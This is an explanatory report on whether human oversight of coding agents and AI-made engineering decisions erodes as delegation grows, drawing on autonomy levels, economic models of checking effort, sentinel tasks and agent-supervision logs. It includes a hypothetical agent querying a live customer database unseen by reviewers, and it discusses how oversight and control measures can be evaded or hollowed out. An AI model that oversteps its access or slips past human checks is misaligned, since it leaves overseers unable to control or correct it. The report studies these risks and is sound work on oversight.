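# Whether Human Oversight of AI-Made Engineering Decisions Will Erode as Delegation Grows

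## What engineering oversight is and how it could erode

Engineering oversight is the checking of technical decisions by people who have the power to stop or reverse them. An engineering decision is any choice about the design, construction, alteration or release of a technical system, such as the thickness of a beam, the alarm limits on an infusion pump, or the order in which a program writes to a database. Engineers checked one another's work long before computers. In 1976, Michael Fagan formalised code inspection at IBM as a sequence of structured meetings. Most software teams today use a lighter form, code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it goes into the product.

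AI systems now write much of the code that engineers review. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and tests code and runs commands over many steps with little or no human input. It runs a language model in a loop. The model calls a tool, for example to open a file or run tests, and uses the result to choose the next step, until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. An engineer who gives an agent a task is delegating, which means letting the agent make decisions while remaining responsible for the result. The engineer still has formal authority, the right to decide. But real authority, meaning effective control, tends to go to whoever has the information, and after an hour of unattended work the agent has most of it.

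As of December 2026, agents complete much skilled work unaided, but their success varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, with success rates of 79% for checking on training runs and 25% for writing the complex code that serves models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on the ordinary work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

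### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice if they press the payment button twice, and a human developer fixes the fault. She decides what the correct result would be (ignoring the second press, or refunding it), chooses a design, writes perhaps forty lines of code and runs the tests. She then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others review before it is merged into the shared code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how the review works. The author or a tool picks one or more reviewers, they comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. After the merge, someone decides when to release the change, often to a small share of customers first, and the engineer on duty can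 roll it back. People therefore decide what the change should do and how to design it, check it in review, and can stop it at the merge or release or reverse it afterwards.

When the same complaint goes to an agent, the developer types a few sentences and the agent proposes a plan, which she can correct before any code exists. She may or may not watch while the agent works. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers supervising agents on their own projects and sorted the supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating the guidance the agent will reuse on later tasks. They started from an older scheme that Thomas Sheridan drew up for the supervision of autopilots and industrial robots. That scheme has no separate stage for waiting, when a developer may well be looking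 at something else.

The agent sometimes pauses with a permission prompt, a request for approval before it takes one action, such as running a command or modifying a file. These prompts matter because, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a command can delete data and a file read can expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. In the shop, an agent might query the live customer database to reproduce the double payment. Whoever reads the pull request later would see forty sensible lines of code but not the query.

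The work still ends in a pull request, with the same reviewers, merge, staged release and rollback as before. The plan and the prompts add two points where a person can stop the work, so oversight has formally increased. But the developer may never have read the code, whereas they would have had a reason for every line they wrote themselves. The independent reviewer, meaning someone other than the person who asked the agent for the work, may therefore be the first informed reader of the change rather than the second, as before.

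### How much the person hands over

The arrangement with the agent determines how many of these points a person uses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades such arrangements by the role they leave to the user.

| Level | Person's role | Division of work | Control left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Full control of the workflow |
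| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for expertise and preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the person only for blockers, credentials and consequential actions | Can approve or refuse what the agent brings forward |
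| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still consult a person before every step, and a weak one can run alone on a simple job. If they are right, a person moves from collaborator to observer because a developer, manager or vendor chooses it, not simply because models improve. They leave open two problems with the approver level: people who approve many requests may start to rubber-stamp them, and the agent has to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

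The levels are better at describing designs than developers' habits. When Wu and colleagues piloted their survey with the five roles, developers found them slow and hard to interpret, so the researchers switched to a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. This may be because one developer can collaborate on a plan in the morning, approve commands after lunch and leave an agent running overnight.

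### Four measures of oversight

A recorded approval is weak evidence that anyone properly checked a decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour, and warn that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Four properties help distinguish real checking from nominal checking. Coverage is the share of AI decisions that a person examines. The detection rate is the share of faulty decisions that the checker catches. Independence is how separate the checker is from whoever requested or produced the work, which matters because people who share a misunderstanding will miss the same fault. The power to stop is the ability to block or undo a decision before it does harm.

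Coverage and detection can move in opposite directions. A reviewer with eight hours a week and 16 changes to read has half an hour for each. If agents double the number of changes and the company still requires human approval for each, coverage stays at 100% but the time per change drops to 15 minutes, and detection will probably drop too. Coverage can also be high for one kind of decision and low for another. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look.

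Independence can conflict with detection. The developer who wrote the request knows best what the change should do, so she may catch faults that a colleague would miss, but she is also the person least likely to notice if the request itself was wrong. The observer described by Feng and colleagues has the power to stop everything with a switch, but has only a log to help decide when to use it.

The detection rate can rise for some kinds of fault while falling for others. Newman and colleagues asked developers at a large software company how AI-assisted coding had changed their reviewing, and 71% agreed that it had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Reviewers who make this shift may catch more bad designs and fewer coding slips. The survey can't show whether they do, because it recorded what developers believe about their own attention and didn't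 count the faults they caught or missed.

### Counting the errors that get through

A short formula connects these measures to the outcome that users care about:

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − q)

N is the number of changes, p is the share that are faulty, and q is the detection rate, the share of all faults that reviewers catch. The total includes faults in changes that nobody opened. If reviewers read a share c of the changes, picked without regard to risk, and catch a share d of the faults in what they read, then q = c × d. For example, q is 30% whether reviewers read every change and catch 30% of the faults, or read half the changes and catch 60% of the faults in that half.

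Better AI can coincide with more escaped errors. As an illustration, suppose a team produces 1,000 changes, 5% of them faulty, and its reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones. Of the 50 faulty changes, 30 go back for repair and 20 escape. The team then adopts a better agent, which doubles output to 2,000 changes and halves the faulty share to 2.5%, so there are still 50 faulty changes. But the reviewers, short of time and used to good work, now catch only 30% of them, so 15 go back and 35 escape.

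In the example, escaped errors per change fell from 2% to 1.75%, so a manager who tracks quality per change would see an improvement even though customers met three-quarters more faults. To bring the total number of escaped errors back to 20 at the new volume and level of attention, the agent's fault rate would have to fall to about 1.4%, less than a third of where it started.

q can also fall without reviewers becoming less careful. Suppose 30 of the original 50 faults were plain and reviewers caught them all, while the other 20 were subtle and reviewers caught none. A better agent then stops making half of the plain ones. Reviewers with the same skill now catch 15 faults out of 35, so q drops from 60% to 43%, though 20 faults escape just as before. The erosion that should worry people is a fall in the share of *equally hard* faults that reviewers catch, or a loss of independence or of the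 power to stop. Few data sets distinguish this erosion from a drop in q caused by a change in the mix of faults.

### Three answers

One view is that growing delegation will erode human oversight. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this case for whole economies, cultures and states in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the steps closely fit an engineering firm. As AI systems come to make better and faster decisions, firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that cede control, and may become uncompetitive. Close supervision would achieve little in any case, because the work is too fast, large and complex for people to follow. Meanwhile, firms and workers who expect machines to take over a task stop investing in the human skill for it, which leaves fewer people able to check the work. All of this could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system seeking power.

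Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that individual reviewers get worse at reviewing. People monitor a system less closely when it usually works (automation complacency), follow its recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias), and over time lose the ability to do or judge the task themselves (deskilling). In the formula, N grows and q shrinks, and q keeps shrinking because each loss of skill weakens the next check. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and offer no measurements of review. Their account also assumes uninterrupted technological progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies as an assumption they share.

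Others expect oversight to shift from single actions to goals, plans and limits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) concede much of the case for erosion. If a human has to approve every AI action, they write, the human usually becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. But they consider this one extreme model of oversight and list many others: audits before and during use, monitoring that calls a person in when behaviour departs from what the designers expected, circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset threshold, access limited to what a task needs, and actions designed to be reversible. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. People would then review far fewer individual decisions without losing control, provided that the limits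 hold and somebody catches the faults they let through.

The two camps differ most over whether competition favors firms that supervise AI closely. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to put those firms at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make business sense, with regulation making firms bear the costs of their own accidents. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's driving unit. They also acknowledge that market pressure did little in social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product. Engineering includes both kinds of case. A bridge collapse prompts an inquiry into who was responsible, but a codebase's quality may decline slowly without anyone investigating or being held responsible. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, the market would correct that kind of decline much less reliably.

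In the more recent *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change, and that existing institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They also see a widening gap between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If the gap persists, people will have the most to contribute in choosing goals and judging designs, which is the work they would do under this answer.

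The remaining answer is that machine checks replace human ones and do better. An automated reviewer can read every change at any hour, with access to the whole codebase and its history. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, proposes letting agents check routine changes and having people review high-risk ones. Some firms have gone further. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid human review of code, while guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require human review of every pull request. Feng and colleagues concede that users can make the result worse by getting involved when the material is too complex for them to understand.

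The arithmetic can support this view. In the example with 2,000 changes, a machine checker that catches 80% of faults would let 10 errors through, half as many as escaped when people reviewed the smaller volume. But if the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the two may share blind spots. The checker could then catch 80% of the faults in a standard test but far fewer of those made by the model that wrote the code. Finding out whether this is happening requires someone who can recognise faults the checker has missed.

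## Economic models of why people check less as AI improves

A firm can record that an engineer approved a change, but it can't see how carefully she checked it. Economists usually analyse this kind of problem by treating attention as effort the worker would rather avoid, and asking what she gains by making it. Three recent models apply this method to people who work with AI. In all three, a better AI can lead people to check less, even if no one is careless or confused, because it changes what checking is worth to them. The papers use the same letters for different quantities, so each definition below applies only to its own model.

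### Who decides and who knows

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole introduced the distinction between formal and real authority in 1997, when they modelled a boss with the right to choose among projects and a subordinate who may know more about them. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the right to sign off.

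Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) rebuilt the 1997 model with an AI doing the boss's research in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a firm must choose a design for a payment system. One candidate is best for the firm, worth B to it and βb to the engineer. Another is the engineer's favourite, worth b to her and αB to the firm. The numbers α and β range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the two sides' interests agree, with 1 meaning they coincide. Some other candidates are so bad that neither side would pick a design without knowing which is which. Either side can always leave the system as it is, which is worth 0 to both.

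At first, nobody knows which design is which. The engineer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1 and finds out with probability e, at a personal cost g(e) that rises more and more steeply with effort. The AI finds out with probability E at no extra cost, and everyone knows E. The firm first decides whether the engineer or the AI has the final say. The engineer then chooses her effort, the party without the final say reports what it found, and the other party picks a design.

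If the engineer has the final say, her expected payoff is

e·b + (1 − e)·E·β·b − g(e)

With probability e she finds her favourite and picks it. Otherwise she falls back on the AI's suggestion, if there is one. A little more effort raises her chance of getting b and lowers, by the same amount, her chance of needing the fallback, which is worth Eβb on average. She stops where that net gain equals the extra cost of effort, g′(e):

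(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e)

If the AI has the final say, her payoff is E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g(e). Her work now counts only when the AI finds nothing, so the condition becomes

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

Because β is at most 1, she works at least as hard when she has the final say as when the AI does. Suppose g(e) = e²/2, so g′(e) = e, with b = 1, E = 0.9 and β = 0.8. Her effort is then 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 when she has the final say and 0.10 when the AI does. Without the AI, it would be 1. If the AI improves to E = 0.99, her effort drops to about 0.21 when she has the final say and 0.01 when the AI does.

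The example also shows how much formal authority can differ from real authority. The engineer has the final say over every decision, but she decides only 28% of them from her own knowledge. In about 65% she accepts the AI's suggestion because she has no better option, and in the remaining 7% neither knows the answer. When the AI has the final say, the share decided from her knowledge is 1%.

When she is in charge, her effort never drops below 1 − β, or 0.2 here, however good the AI becomes. She keeps investigating because the AI's choice isn't quite the one she wants. For instance, an engineer who will be on call for the new system may want a sturdier design than the firm does. If β were 1, she would lose that motive, and her effort would approach zero under either arrangement as the AI improved.

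### When an imperfect AI is worse than none

Lower effort need not hurt the firm, since the AI does more of the work. Whether it does depends on the firm's own payoff, which under AI authority is E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B. Using the same cost function and b = 1, effort is 1 − E, so the payoff in units of B is E + α(1 − E)². Without an AI the engineer makes full effort, always finds her favourite, and the firm gets α. The AI is therefore worth having only if

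E + α(1 − E)² > α, which simplifies to E > 2 − 1/α

With α = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.89. Below it, the firm does worse by giving an AI the final say than by using no AI. The firm does worst when the AI finds the best design 44% of the time, getting 0.72 instead of the 0.90 it gets without AI. If β = 1, leaving the engineer in charge doesn't prevent this loss, because the firm then gets α(1 − E) + E², which is more than it gets without AI only when E exceeds 0.9.

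This result depends heavily on how good the engineer is without AI. With b = 1, she always finds the answer by herself. If b is 0.5, so that she finds it half the time, any AI is better than none under AI authority. A firm has the most reason to worry where its engineers do nearly faultless work alone and would sharply reduce their effort with AI help.

It also matters who has the final say. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, the payoffs favour giving it to the engineer when E is below 0.8 and to the AI when E is above 0.8. (The working paper gives a simpler rule for this cost function, that the AI should decide whenever αβ ≤ 1, but its payoff formulas don't support that rule.) In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, Susan Athey explains that a firm might leave people in charge even when an AI would decide better, because "that motivates them to pay attention".

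The basic model assumes that an AI that fails finds nothing, and that everyone can see this. This fits software badly, because when a coding agent fails, it often hands over a change that looks finished. Athey and colleagues address part of this problem in an extension where the AI sometimes recommends a worse project. An engineer in charge then works harder because her fallback is less attractive, and they conclude that a firm may even gain from an AI whose suggestions its staff dislike. But the extension still assumes that everyone knows how often the AI makes bad recommendations.

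*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, directly tested the central prediction that people work less when they have a more accurate AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and paid them their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. They judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability passed a threshold, and he scored their answers against the applicants' real test results. He randomly gave them a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told them which accuracy to expect.

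Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, as the model predicts, and their judgments were worse. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that accounted for their confidence, but not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Two other results fit the model poorly. Recruiters with either imperfect AI did better on average than recruiters with none, so neither tool was in the harmful range. Those with the 75% AI also spent more time than those working alone, whereas the model predicts that any AI should reduce effort. Perhaps they spent the extra time questioning suggestions they could see were fallible. Most of the weaker AI's advantage came from more experienced recruiters.

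### When it pays to hand over work unchecked

Athey and colleagues let the engineer choose only how hard to look. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker also chooses whether to use the AI in the first place. For each task she picks d, the probability of delegating it, and s, the effort she spends checking the result, both between 0 and 1. She succeeds with probability p_w when she does the task by hand, and the AI succeeds with probability p_a. Checking reveals a share φ(s) of the AI's errors, and she redoes those tasks by hand. The overall chance of success is

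(1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

The terms cover tasks the worker does successfully by hand, tasks the AI does successfully, and AI errors that the worker catches and corrects. Doing a task by hand requires effort C_w from her, and checking requires effort C_v(s). She gains b_W from a success and loses ℓ_W from a failure. Her institution gains b_I from a success and loses ℓ_I from a failure, but bears only a fraction ξ of her effort.

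Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task (β) and how reliably they check it (α). The paper's default example uses C_w = 5(1 − β), C_v(s) = s and φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). The worker succeeds 75% of the time, and the AI, which costs nothing to run, succeeds 65% of the time. The stakes are b_W = 8 and ℓ_W = 6 for the worker, and b_I = 14 and ℓ_I = 12 for the institution, with ξ = 0.3. For a worker of medium efficiency (β = 0.5) who checks poorly (α = 0.1), the options compare as follows.

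| Way of working | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0 | 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75 |
| AI, unchecked | 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 | 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9 |
| AI, checked with full effort (s = 1) | 2.6 | 5.7 |

In the model, a worker delegates every task to the AI and checks none of its output, which leaves her institution worse off by 1.85 per task than before AI. She knows exactly how unreliable the AI is, but even full checking would catch only one in six of its errors, too few to justify the effort for her.

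A colleague with the same efficiency but a checking reliability of 1 would also delegate, but she would spend about two-thirds of the maximum checking effort and catch 58% of the AI's errors. The institution would get about 8.5 from her, compared with the 6.75 it got from each of them before AI. She would now be the more valuable of the two only because she can check better, an effect Huang and colleagues call verification amplification.

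Small differences in efficiency can also produce abrupt switches. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in d, because it equals her payoff by hand plus d times the gain from delegating. She therefore does best by delegating everything if the gain is positive and nothing otherwise. For poor checkers in the example, the gain changes sign at β = 0.72. A worker at 0.73 gets 3.15 by hand and 3.10 from the AI, so she keeps all her work. A worker at 0.71 would get 3.05 by hand, so she delegates all of it. The institution gets about 7.1 from the first worker and 4.9 from the second.

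Improving the AI shifts the switching point. Suppose a more efficient worker, with β = 0.8, also checks poorly. When she works by hand, her payoff is 3.5 and her institution's is 7.2. Once the AI's success rate passes about 68%, she delegates everything to it without checking, and the institution's payoff drops to about 5.6. That payoff recovers fully only when the AI's success rate reaches about 74%, almost her own rate of 75%. In this example, the institution is therefore worse off when the AI is good enough for the worker to prefer delegating but still less valuable to the institution than her own work.

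The jump comes partly from the model's mathematics. When Huang and colleagues add a cost term that grows with delegation, workers split their tasks and the transition becomes smooth. A company's average would also change gradually if its engineers switched at different times. The firmer prediction is that, after AI arrives, people's skill at checking should explain the quality of their results better than their speed at doing the work does. A company could refute this by measuring both before AI arrives and finding that speed still predicts quality better afterward.

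Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the quantities from real records, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 45% of cases. With the AI's output, the clinician matched them in 40%, and the AI alone matched them in 37%. If the model's assumptions hold, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. They offer this as an illustration and don't claim that it tests the model.

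### Paying for attention when errors are rare

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that paying people for correct results, an obvious remedy for reduced checking, gets more expensive as AI improves. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reviewers must spend effort on output that is almost always right, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises with the AI's reliability. A firm may then delay adopting the better AI, accept its occasional failures without human review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

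Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. The AI is wrong with probability p. A worker who makes effort e, at cost c(e), catches and corrects a share q(e) of its errors, so q is the detection rate. If the firm pays R for each correct output, her expected payoff is

R·(1 − p·(1 − q(e))) − c(e)

and her best effort satisfies R·p·q′(e) = c′(e). The AI's error rate multiplies the reward. At an error rate of 1%, someone who approves everything unread still collects R on 99 tasks out of 100, and careful reading can affect only the last one.

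With q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the condition becomes R = e/p. To sustain an effort of 0.5, which catches half the errors, the firm must pay 50 per correct output at a 1% error rate and 500 at 0.1%. In both cases, the effort costs the worker only 0.125 per task. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar free-riding effect in investment work, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

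Better-designed contracts reduce the problem. Yin and colleagues allow any payment rule that rewards correct outputs, including rules that use random spot checks or comparisons with other reviewers, and prove that the expected payment must still grow without limit as p approaches zero. But for a worker who doesn't mind risk, their general lower bound on that payment grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When p falls from 1% to 0.1%, the bound rises by half, whereas a flat reward per correct output has to rise tenfold.

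Both proofs also assume that the worker's pay can never fall below zero. Suppose the firm could pay a fixed wage and fine the worker 50 for each error she missed. At a 1% error rate, she would make the same effort of 0.5, and the fines would average 0.25 per task. At 0.1%, the fine would have to be 500, but the average would still be 0.25. Employers can rarely fine engineers like this, but they can dismiss them or pass them over for promotion, and legal liability can also expose them to large losses. The paradox is therefore most severe for one-off tasks by anonymous workers. It is weaker for an engineer with a career to protect, provided that missed errors can be traced to her and she values the job enough.

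If the theory is right, a fixed accuracy bonus should produce less effort as AI errors become rarer, and a larger bonus should restore it. Evidence on bonuses is mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters working without assistance scored 67.3% with no accuracy bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AI assistance, the bonus also didn't significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance, though it appeared to help on harder examples.

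The effect of a bonus seems to depend on what it rewards. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted images with AI advice, and kept the maximum pay at £1.80 for everyone. One group earned a bonus for every correct answer they worked out themselves, and some of them pursued the bonus at the expense of good results. Another group earned it only on images where the AI had low confidence, and they relied less on bad advice and performed better. Bonuses aimed at likely errors can evidently work, at least for small sums on a simple task, but the firm needs to know where errors are likely. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon similarly conclude that people can oversee an AI more cheaply if its weaknesses are predictable.

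### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, in which the firm plants an error that it already knows about. Each task is a sentinel with probability ρ, and the worker earns a bonus b whenever she corrects one. She knows how often sentinels come, but must choose her effort before she can tell which tasks they are. If she doesn't mind risk, her best effort satisfies

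ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

Effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. With the same functions as before, e = ρ·b, so a sentinel rate of 5% and a bonus of 10 sustain an effort of 0.5 whether the AI errs once in a hundred tasks or once in a million. The average bonus is 0.25 per task.

The saving is large, but dividing payments by the number of *real* errors caught shows a limit. The figures below exclude base pay and the cost of making the sentinels.

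| AI error rate | Reward needed per correct output | Paid per real error caught, accuracy reward | Paid per real error caught, sentinels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| 1% | 50 | 9,950 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999,500 | 526 |

Sentinels keep attention affordable per task, but when the AI becomes ten times more reliable, catching each real error costs ten times as much. If that is more than a missed error would cost the firm, skipping the review is cheaper. A firm may therefore stop human review of routine work even after it has solved the incentive problem.

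The method works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones without doing the check. If planted bugs have a recognisable style, a reviewer can look for that style, collect the bonuses and skim everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors. One is to alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in bulk. The other is to reuse mistakes that people have already corrected, which are harder to spot because they are genuine. Both have drawbacks for coding agents. Last year's mistakes may not resemble those of this year's agent, and a better agent makes fewer new ones to collect. A bug planted in forty lines of code also can't test whether the reviewer would notice that the agent had queried a live customer database. Somebody also has to make sure that no planted bug reaches customers.

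Sentinels also let the firm estimate the detection rate directly, because it knows where they are and can count the share that reviewers catch. With a hundred sentinels, it could estimate a rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points. If the firm keeps the sentinels' difficulty constant, a decline in the rate over time would mean that reviewers are getting worse at catching equally hard faults.

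Airport security has long used a form of the idea called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulations, using survey and protein data and workers who behaved as the theory assumes. If a team's reviewers kept finding the planted errors but got worse at detecting natural ones as the AI improved, that would count against the scheme in practice.

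### What changes when nobody knows the error rate

All these models let people know how often the AI fails. Two further papers show how much depends on that, and both begin with a case where less checking does no harm. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats review as a search. If a draft contains a fault, a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it. Repairing it takes R minutes, while a fault that escapes costs c minutes later, often someone else's. With p again as the AI's error rate, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total, including the later cost, checks for

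V = κ·ln(p/p†) minutes, where p† = κ/(c − R)

and doesn't check at all once p falls below p†. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, p† is about 0.85%. At an AI error rate of 10% she checks for about 12 minutes and catches 92% of the faults. At 1% she checks for less than a minute and catches 15%. Yet the share of drafts that go out with a fault is 0.85% both times, because the better AI makes up exactly for the lighter check.

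A steep fall in the detection rate can therefore be a sensible response to better AI. But more errors will still escape in total if the team uses the time saved to produce more. The exact balance depends on the assumed search process. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the escape rate drifted as the AI changed.

This reassurance does not hold if the reviewer is overconfident in the AI. If the same reviewer believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is, and its true error rate is above 8.5%, she saves about 12 minutes per task at first but lets ten times as many faults through. After counting later repairs, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per task. Underestimating the AI's reliability tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. A reviewer also cannot quickly learn the true error rate from experience. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, she would need to check 352 drafts in a row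 carefully without finding a fault, and she would have to start the count again for a new model or an unfamiliar kind of task.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a compatible result for a worker who divides limited capacity among projects. If she judges the AI accurately, total output rises as the AI improves, because she moves effort to additional projects. If she overrates it, better AI reduces total output over some range. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly.

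These findings seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' model, in which a worker harms her institution even though her beliefs are perfectly accurate. The models differ in whom a mistake harms. Lijo's reviewer treats all the time spent later as her own, and Qi and Wang's worker maximises the same output by which they judge the system. Huang and colleagues' worker has less to lose from a failure than her institution does. Accurate information should help wherever people overrate the AI, but it won't make someone check for errors that mostly harm others.

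The same logic may apply to machine reviewers. Lijo had an AI check AI-written briefs against company filings, with explicit costs for checking and for missed errors. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more when errors were more frequent, but its checking was all or nothing, switching near the rate at which checking became worthwhile given those costs. When told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment involved one model and no human reviewers, but it suggests that replacing people with software that applies the same trade-off won't by itself solve a firm's problem.

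### Pride, habit and limited capacity

The standard objection to models like these is that they ignore that engineers also check because they care about the work. Whether this care sustains oversight depends on what engineers take pride in. Suppose a reviewer gets satisfaction v from each real error she catches. In Yin and colleagues' example, her effort becomes p·(R + v), so the incentive from pride shrinks as errors become rarer, just as the bonus does. If she instead gets satisfaction w from each unit of careful reading, whether or not she finds an error, her effort is p·R + w, and w doesn't shrink as the AI improves. Oversight should therefore hold up better in a profession that honours thorough reviews than in one that celebrates spectacular catches. Knowledge at Wharton is more pessimistic, arguing that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

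Enjoyment also affects how carefully people check. Gans models workers who volunteer unpaid time for tasks they like in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*. An engineer who enjoys reading code may review it far more carefully than her pay would justify, while one who mainly enjoyed writing code has given the part of the job she liked to the agent. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which working with AI improved people's performance but weakened their intrinsic motivation.

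Some influences on checking are unrelated to incentives. Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group gave about 1,200 managers identical documents and varied only the stated author. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, managers reviewed the work less carefully when they thought of the AI as a coworker rather than software. None of the models predicts this, because the label changed neither the documents nor the managers' pay.

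Capacity is a more basic limit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that even well-motivated supervisors can review only a limited amount, and that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so very accurate output may become harder to verify. Bonuses and sentinels can do little to help a reviewer who is already trying as hard as she can.

A firm could test whether its reviewers are saving effort or have reached their limit by raising the bonus for a random half of them and scoring everyone on planted errors (sentinels). The higher bonus should improve detection only if reviewers were saving effort. The weak response to bonuses in *Human-AI Complementarity* is consistent with a capacity limit, but the bonuses may also have been too small to matter.

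## Records of how coding agents are supervised and their code reviewed

If engineers ration their attention as the economic models assume, records of their work should show less checking as agents improve. Coding tools and code-hosting sites log much of the relevant behaviour, such as when someone approves a command, interrupts an agent, comments on a change or merges it. The logs omit faults that nobody notices, so they are better evidence about coverage and independence than about the detection rate.

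### Supervision while the agent works

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default for approval before it ran commands or modified files. Users could instead turn on full auto-approval, which let the agent take every action without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's logs to examine how these choices vary with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the results, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 or more used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

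More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing the next prompt, while a user who has turned prompts off has to interrupt it. Part of the increase may therefore come from users interrupting the agent where they would once have refused a prompt. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how often people stepped in when the agent was going wrong, which is what the logs would need to record.

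The trend in auto-approval is also hard to interpret. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to give up manual approval from the start. Anthropic adds, in a piece reprinted as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the product required manual approval by default, so some people may have changed a setting that never suited them.

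The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. A 45-minute turn lasts as long as sixty median turns, and the user may see none of the choices the agent makes during it. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

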